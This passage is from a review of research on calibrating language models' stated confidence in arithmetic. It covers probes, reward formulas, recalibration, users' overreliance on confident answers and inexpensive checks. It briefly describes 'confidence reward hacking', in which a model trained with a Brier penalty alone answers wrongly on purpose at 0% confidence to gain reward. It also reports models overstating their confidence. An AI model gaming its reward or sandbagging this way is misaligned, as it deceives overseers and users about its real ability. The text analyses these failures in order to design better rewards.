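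The same selection could help a probe find the correct digit. In this example, the model gets the carry wrong in 10 of every 11 difficult sums, so a probe could do well by predicting the carry the model did not use. Sun and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult sums, so their results do not rule this out. Even a sign of difficulty would be useful for a model whose stated confidence is the same for every answer, but it would not separate right answers from wrong ones among the difficult sums.

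### Finding and redoing doubtful steps

The signs of error also appear within a chain of thought. Sun and colleagues took GSM8K word problems that need only addition, replaced their numbers with random three-digit ones and had the model write each step as an equation. In one problem, the model had to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour and answered 2,745 instead of 2,645.

Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. The network therefore seems to represent sums in much the same way with or without a story around them. When the model could write its reasoning in ordinary sentences, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

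The researchers also used a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. Since about half the steps in the set were wrong, it probably missed many errors. For each flagged step, the program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model complete the same equation again.

With the most successful messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. A message saying that the step was definitely wrong led to 16 corrections and made one correct step wrong. Locating a mistake therefore helps little if the model repeats the calculation that produced it. The model might correct more steps by using a different method, as GLM-Z1 did when it added its partial products in a new order, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

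### Why a reward for correct answers leaves doubt unreported

Developers can train the model to report when its answer may be wrong, instead of attaching a separate detector. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

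Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model has good reason to trust. The reward also ignores stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6 whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence.

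They therefore subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the reward is highest when the model states the true probability. The remaining p² rises with p, so the reward is also higher when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the three rewards compare as follows.

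| Response | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| States 90% | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| States 99% | 0.60 | −0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier penalty is proper, but using it alone can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. In the table, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is better than the −0.24 for an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and report that it can happen in training on real sets of questions.

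Some proper scoring rules remain unsafe even with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest report of 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer still scores higher. Tan and colleagues prove that with the Brier penalty the combination is safe as long as the penalty weighs no more than the reward for correctness.

They also describe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives a model that states confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 60%, stating 80% instead lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by only 0.038. The expected Brier penalty rises by 0.04 for either mistake. Such a rule suits tasks where a confident error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

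Even a perfect reward can only train a model to report information that the network has. If nothing inside the model distinguishes its wrong sums from its right ones, its best policy is to give its overall accuracy as its confidence in every sum, which does not help a user find the mistakes.

### Training on factual questions

The best-documented improvement is on factual questions. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on five question sets, none of which tests arithmetic. Two contain general questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions), and three require combining several facts. The training reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' formula.

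Accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%. The share of wrong answers with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. However, ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was initially about 0.52. If those averages are correct, the starting ECE is too low, and the improvement may be larger than reported.

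The training seems to have used information the network already had. Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations at the point where it writes its confidence, before and after training, and found their overall arrangement almost unchanged in every layer.

They also used the same model to compare training with methods that need less compute. "Asking again" means prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Rescaling adjusts the stated confidence afterwards with a formula fitted to earlier results.

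| Method | Exactly correct | ECE | Wrong answers above 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking again | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Rescaling, adjusted to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised training on confidence levels | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Training with the Brier-type reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Reward training did best on all three measures, though the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. In the paper's own breakdown of errors, 35% of the trained model's wrong answers had confidence above 50%, not 3.2%. Some miscalibration remained. In a test with repeated answers, those given with about 60% confidence were right only 38% of the time, and those given with about 90% confidence were right 78% of the time.

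In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. This could suit arithmetic, where an error usually starts at one step. Judging from their averages, training raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from 46% to 82%, but also raised the share of right answers with one from 3% to 36%. Much of the change therefore came from the model using the marker more often overall rather than more accurately.

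### Training on mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on mathematics problems, once with the correctness reward alone and once with the Brier penalty added. On three datasets, including GSM8K, ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after training for correctness alone and 0.10 with the penalty. After training for correctness alone, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.47, no better than guessing, so this training lowered ECE by improving the answers, not by making stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

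This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models, which developers train largely for correctness, are often better calibrated than ordinary ones. But the reward is only one influence on stated confidence. Training for correctness can also teach a model to try alternatives and revise its steps, and their experiments with edited chains suggest that having these attempts and revisions in the chain helps the model judge its answer.

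Models' habit of stating high confidence also limits what the Brier penalty can achieve. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model actually writes. They show that the push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to

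$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where π_i is the probability that the model states value i, u_i is the average reward for stating it, and ū is the average over all the values the model might state.

A model that almost never expresses doubt learns only very slowly to express it, even when doing so earns a higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 40% in the other one. The training push towards 40% is then about 0.003. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

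Wang and colleagues address this with CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, a program draws 50 responses and gives each one a confidence target, the average of the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 responses are correct, the target is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80% for each correct response and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 30% for each wrong one. The 50 targets average 60%, which equals the success rate.

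The program then selects the same number of responses for each target value, so the model is trained on low confidence as often as high. It trains the model to state the target value for both right and wrong responses, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ECE, eight mathematics tests | AUROC, eight mathematics tests | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
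|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.306 | 0.66 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.056 | 0.79 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.028 | 0.82 |

Across the eight tests, which include hard competition problems, the model averaged 59% correct before training. The two training stages together cut ECE on these tests to a quarter of its original value and clearly improved AUROC. On GSM8K, the model was right about 94% of the time before training. CalibSFT alone made it badly underconfident on that test, with an implied average confidence of about 64%, probably because the balanced examples taught it to state low values as often as high ones. Reinforcement learning corrected the underconfidence.

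*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* gave each training question a confidence level based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. In the planned experiment, a filter kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so almost every example had a high level, and training lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.51. Without the filter, training raised it to 0.77.

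After this change, the model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% in nearly every answer. Its 95% answers were right only 77% of the time, and its 5% answers were right 22% of the time, so the percentages separated answers that were probably right from those that were probably wrong but were not accurate probabilities. Accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%.

### Rewards for doubt in the intermediate numbers

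Wang and Zhang trained token confidence instead of stated confidence. They measured it by the certainty score of the least certain number the model computes in a solution. The reward increases in proportion to this score if the final answer is right and decreases in proportion to it if the answer is wrong.

This reward is not proper, because it pushes the model to state full or zero confidence rather than the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose gains and losses have equal weight, so the model gains its stated confidence c for a right answer and loses c for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which is highest at full confidence. If the chance is below 50%, the average reward is highest at zero confidence.

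It may still help separate right solutions from wrong ones. The table shows how many solutions scored above 0.5 on every computed number.

| Model and type of solution | Ordinary training | Wang and Zhang's training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | 24.4% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right | 20.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right | 13.1% | 16.7% |

After the new training, Llama was about twice as likely to be confident throughout a right solution as throughout a wrong one. If a program judged solutions only by whether Llama was confident throughout, its AUROC would rise from 0.48 to 0.58, which is still weak.

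The confidence reward may not account for all of the improvement, because the two versions of each model also differed in their earlier training. One learned from full worked solutions and the other from plans without numbers. Wang and Zhang found that the reward alone raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, but they did not report its separate effect on confident errors.

### How far training goes beyond prompting

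Prompts mostly change a model's general level of confidence. In Fang and colleagues' study, for example, the quiz record lowered ECE on GSM8K without consistently raising AUROC. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training with the Brier reward raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.68 to 0.79, and CalibSFT brought it to 0.82. But prompting can sometimes raise AUROC by as much. In Yoon and colleagues' study, three examples of exploratory reasoning raised GLM-4's AUROC on trivia from 0.63 to 0.80.

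The gain on easy problems is smaller than it appears from the AUROC. After both stages of training, Qwen3-8B got 94.77% of GSM8K problems right, with a Brier score of 0.0465. A program that assigned 94.77% confidence to every answer would score 0.9477 × 0.0523 = 0.0496, which is slightly worse. About 52 of every 1,000 answers were still wrong, and in nearly one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence. Some of these errors may come from faulty answer keys.

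Training a model to report its confidence may expose errors that agreement between repeated solutions misses. If a model makes the same mistake in all 50 solutions to a multiplication, its agreement confidence is 100%, but CalibSFT checks the solutions against the answer key and sets a target confidence of 0%. The model could learn from this to doubt similar products, if its activations distinguish them from those it gets right. No one has yet tested this on bare arithmetic, and Sun and colleagues' main experiments with probes covered only addition.

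## Relying on stated confidence in practice

Anyone who uses a language model for arithmetic has to decide which answers to check. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much effort a check takes. The model's stated confidence helps only if it matches the actual chance that the answer is right.

### When to accept an answer unchecked

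Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that always finds the error. Accepting the answer unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, so it is the cheaper choice only when

$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With L = 100 and c = 1, p must exceed 0.99. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same rule to programs that sort IT help desk requests. The penalty is 5 for a wrong assignment and 1 for having a person sort the request, so a program should assign a request itself only if p is at least 0.80.

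In this rule, p is the share of answers that are right, not the confidence the model states. If answers stated at 99% are right only 90% of the time, accepting one without checking it carries an average loss of 10, compared with 1 for checking it.

Stated confidence can also be too low. Judging from the published figures, one of Gupta's programs, a simple statistical classifier, was right in about 85% of the cases to which it assigned 60% to 70% confidence. Of five cut-offs, the one with the lowest average cost per request was therefore 60% rather than 80%, and it reduced that cost from 0.763 to 0.472.

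In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) estimate L as the amount a user would pay to avoid one error. For a medical diagnosis, they take $500,000 as the cost of a malpractice suit and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives about $333 per error. This figure covers only the legal cost, not the harm to the patient. A wrong sum in a draft budget might take five minutes to fix, while the same mistake in a drug dose could do far more harm, so no single confidence level is safe for every use.

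A strict threshold also takes a lot of evidence to verify. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of a model's answers at a given confidence level are wrong, a user would have to check 299 of them and find no errors.

### What recalibration can repair

If a model consistently overstates its confidence, a user can correct for this using its past answers. The user groups those answers by stated confidence, calculates the share that were right at each level, and uses that share instead of the model's figure from then on. For example, if 90% of the answers given with 99% confidence were right, the user treats a stated 99% as 90%.

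*Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction of this kind on Qwen-7B's token confidence in multiple-choice mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams. It reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.324 to 0.139. The errors it has to handle can have very high confidence. On one question about vectors, the model's wrong answer had a confidence of 98% or 99% by all three measures in the paper.

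Recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that carry the same confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that any correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on that order.

An invented example shows the loss this causes. Two models each answer 1,000 problems and get 900 right, and an error again counts as a loss of 100 and a check as a loss of 1. The first model states 99% confidence in every answer. The second states high confidence in 800 answers, of which one is wrong, and low confidence in 200, of which 99 are wrong.

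| After recalibration | ECE | AUROC | Best policy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.50 | Check all 1,000 answers | 1,000 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.94 | Check the 200 low-confidence answers | 300 |

Before recalibration, a user who believed the first model's stated confidence of 99% might have accepted every answer, at a cost of 10,000. Correcting the ECE saves most of that money. The remaining difference between 1,000 and 300 comes from AUROC, which recalibration cannot raise.

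Some real models behave like the first one. Gupta had four language models sort 1,000 help-desk requests into eight categories and state their confidence, with and without 24 labelled examples in the prompt. Implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| No examples → 24 examples | Accuracy | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% → 45.9% | 83% → 100% | 0.655 → 0.500 |
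| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.0% → 47.7% | 69% → 86% | 0.671 → 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% → 44.7% | 82% → 97% | 0.555 → 0.509 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.8% → 25.5% | 81% → 85% | 0.513 → 0.601 |

The examples made three of the four models more accurate and raised the stated confidence of all four. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was 100% for every request, although more than half of its answers were wrong. These results support the suspicion that correct examples raise stated confidence, at least in sorting requests. However, the required answer format included a confidence value, so the models may have copied a high value from the examples.

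Llama's higher AUROC is misleading. With examples in the prompt, the program could not read 15% of Llama's replies, and Gupta scored these as wrong answers with zero confidence, which is enough on its own to explain the rise.

Recalibration on 500 other requests lowered ECE to between 0.014 and 0.049 in all eight conditions but changed AUROC by at most 0.007. GPT-4o-mini's constant 100% confidence became a constant 48%. At the 80% threshold, in seven of the eight conditions, every request then went to a person. Only Claude Haiku with examples assigned any requests itself, 19 of 1,000. All 19 assignments were correct, but with so few cases its true accuracy could be as low as 82%.

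### When the questions change

A correction can also fail when the new questions differ from those it was fitted on. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models state the probability that another model's answers were correct, across eight kinds of task, including GSM8K word problems. They then fitted a correction on one kind of task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations of model and tasks.

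| Correction | Brier score got worse, fitted on another task | Brier score got worse, fitted on 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustable number | 13% | 9% |
| Two adjustable numbers | 34% | 12% |

The more flexible correction fits the old task more closely, so it is riskier to apply to a new one. It did harm in 55% of transfers for four stronger models, whose original confidence was more accurate. A correction that suited an older model could therefore make a stronger model's confidence less accurate.

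A confidence correction fitted on one mathematics test can do poorly on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) transferred several corrections between two collections of problems, GSM8K and PolyMath. One variant of the paper's own method had low calibration error on the collection used to fit it, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities on the other.

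Differences in difficulty are a likely cause. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true probability was 10%. When it meant within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Lowering every stated confidence by ten points would make it more accurate on the hard questions but less accurate on the easy ones.

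As with confidence examples, a correction fitted to two-digit sums would probably be wrong for four-digit products, so keeping a separate record for each operation and problem length is safer. These records are easier to build in arithmetic than in most subjects, because a program can generate any number of problems with known answers.

### How people respond to confident answers

Many users never see a percentage, only wording such as "It's definitely 1,682". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how often such wording accompanies errors and how people react to it. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 questions from the MMLU exam in each of five languages. Every prompt contained ten example answers, half worded with certainty and half with doubt. Human raters, and classifiers trained on their ratings, then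 sorted the models' phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty.

On average across languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its answers were strongly worded, while the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

For the second part, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

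| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The last two rows show an estimate of how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong, calculated by multiplying the rate of reliance by the rate of error. The estimate combines results from geography questions and exam questions, and it assumes that people are as likely to trust a wrong answer as a right one.

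More hedging would not necessarily make users more careful. GPT-4o used weak wording more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. People also tend to rely on answers with no expression of certainty even more than on strongly worded ones, which matters for arithmetic because the usual reply is just a number.

Participants in the geography task never saw the answer, but an experiment with calculators suggests that people often miss arithmetic errors even when they do see it. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave university students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to some results. It gave 60 for 1,994 − 1,942 instead of 52, and only 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem corrected the answer or retyped the calculation. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it gave 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109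 did either.

When LaCour and colleagues raised the calculator's error to 120% in a second study, 61% of users reacted to the error in the subtraction but only 15% to the one in the division. Students with better number skills were more likely to notice. In a third study, the chance to win a gift card was associated with better scores on the mathematics questions but not with significantly more suspicion of the calculator.

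Students have good reason to trust a calculator and may watch a chatbot more closely. But a language model's errors can be much smaller than 15%. In Bolton and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by about 1% on average.

The certainty an AI expresses also affects how confident people are in their own decisions, although the effect can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when an AI adviser expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty.

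One explanation is that chatbots lack the signs by which people recognise doubt in each other. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes the researcher Danny Oppenheimer, who mentions a furrowed brow and a slow reply. Asking a model afterwards how well it did may not help either. In a study Oppenheimer co-wrote, Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, then estimated that it had recognised 14.

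### Learners who cannot check the steps

Learners are especially vulnerable to confident errors because checking a step requires the skill they are still learning. Mao and colleagues raise this concern about mathematics teaching. The calculator experiments support it, since people with stronger number skills were more likely to suspect wrong answers.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined a model's feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students notice, which mostly frustrate or distract them, from convincing but wrong explanations, which may leave them with false ideas. *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) warns of the same danger in mathematics tutoring. Both suggest that lasting misconceptions could result, but neither measures them. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) adds that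 students who are already confused have particular trouble detecting errors. A human assistant can recheck a doubtful statement or ask the instructor.

Learners with a calculator can check the written steps as well as the final answer. In the earlier multiplication of 47 by 36, they can enter the whole problem to see that 1,682 is wrong, then enter each line to find the slip in 47 × 6 = 272. But a calculator cannot show that a solution multiplied where it should have divided, so a learner who does not understand the method still needs a teacher.

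### Checks that do not depend on stated confidence

Arithmetic offers better checks than asking the model how sure it is. They differ in the errors they catch and in what they cost.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Slips in calculation | Misread problems, skipped programs and miscopied results | Almost nothing per sum |
| Inverse operation | Most slips | Misread problems and mistakes that the check repeats | About one extra calculation |
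| Repeated sampling | Errors that vary between solutions | Errors that most solutions share | N times the computation for N solutions |
| A person | Slips and misread problems | Errors that the person overlooks or never receives | Minutes of paid time |

Running code takes so little effort that stated confidence hardly matters for bare sums. If the loss from running a check is 0.001 and the loss from an error is 100, the user should skip the check only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds 0.99999. For a word problem, the program calculates whatever expression the model wrote, so the answer will still be wrong if the model misread the problem.

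An inverse operation can test an answer: adding 897 and 55 tests 952 − 55 = 897, and dividing 1,682 by 36 tests 47 × 36 = 1,682. The division gives about 46.7 instead of 47, so that product is wrong. A calculator or another person should do this check if possible. If the model does it, a new chat that asks only for 897 + 55 is probably safer, because the model may repeat the expected result, 952, if it is already in the chat.

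Casting out nines is a quicker check. It replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, which is the same as the remainder of its digit sum. Since 36 leaves 0, 47 × 36 must also leave 0. The digits of 1,682 add up to 17, which leaves 8, so 1,682 is wrong. A single missed carry changes the result by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 9, so the check always catches it.

But the check misses misalignment errors that shift a number to the left. A shift of one place multiplies the number by ten, which adds nine times its value to the sum and leaves the remainder unchanged. The misaligned answer of 5,679,006 to 555,555 + 123,456 therefore passes. A rough estimate catches this error, because the sum must be below 700,000. Together, the two checks cover the two most common mistakes in Bie and colleagues' long sums.

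Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that repeated sampling multiplies the cost and waiting time by the number of solutions sampled. Token probabilities need only one solution, but many commercial services do not provide them. Zellinger and Thomson warn that repeated attempts at the same problem do not reliably produce a right answer.

Comparing answers from different models or prompts can add information that stated confidence lacks. In Gupta's tests, agreement among the eight combinations of model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 0.67 for stated confidence. Measuring this agreement takes eight runs per decision.

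Sending low-confidence answers to a person for review works only if the model expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong. The person should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence answers to estimate how many are wrong.

People also miss errors. If a check finds only a share d of them, it is worth making only when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c$$

About one in five calculator users reacted to the wrong subtraction. If a glance at a model's answer catches errors at that rate (d = 0.2), and the loss from an error is L = 100 against c = 1 for the glance, then glancing is worthwhile only when the probability that the answer is correct, p, is below 0.95. It still misses four in five errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a person and a model working together against each working alone, at equal time and cost. Evaluators should also monitor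 the reviewer's workload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a scheme that passes doubtful cases from a cheap model to a stronger one and then to a human. If the models differ greatly in cost or accuracy, the scheme may use only one of them.

The most accurate model is not always the best first model in such a scheme. On hard mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on its own but worked better as the first stage, because it was better at judging which of its answers were wrong. If waiting time did not matter, sending every problem straight to a strong reasoning model usually beat the other two-stage schemes once an error cost more than about $0.10. At the time, even the best reasoning models cost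 only $0.01 to $0.10 per question, far less than a few minutes of a person's time.

### What an evaluation should report

To apply the cost rule, a user needs to know how often answers at a given confidence are right for the kind of problem at hand. An evaluation should therefore report four results for each prompt and problem length:

- **Accuracy**, with the number of problems and the number of errors.
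- **The confident-error rate**, as a share of all answers and as a share of wrong answers, with the threshold used.
- **Calibration**, as ECE or the Brier score, together with average confidence to show the direction of the error.
- **AUROC**.

Evaluators should report AUROC separately for each problem length, because a high AUROC over the whole test may reflect only differences in difficulty between short and long problems. They should also test every prompt on the same problems and name the model version and the measure of confidence.

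Easy tests may produce too few errors to support a conclusion. A model with 99% accuracy makes about ten mistakes on 1,000 problems. If eight of the ten are confident, the true share of confident errors could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. The evaluator can generate more problems of the same length until there are enough errors to compare.

Evaluators should also count the replies their program could not read, and explain how they scored those replies. Such replies can distort AUROC, as they probably did for Llama-3-8B.
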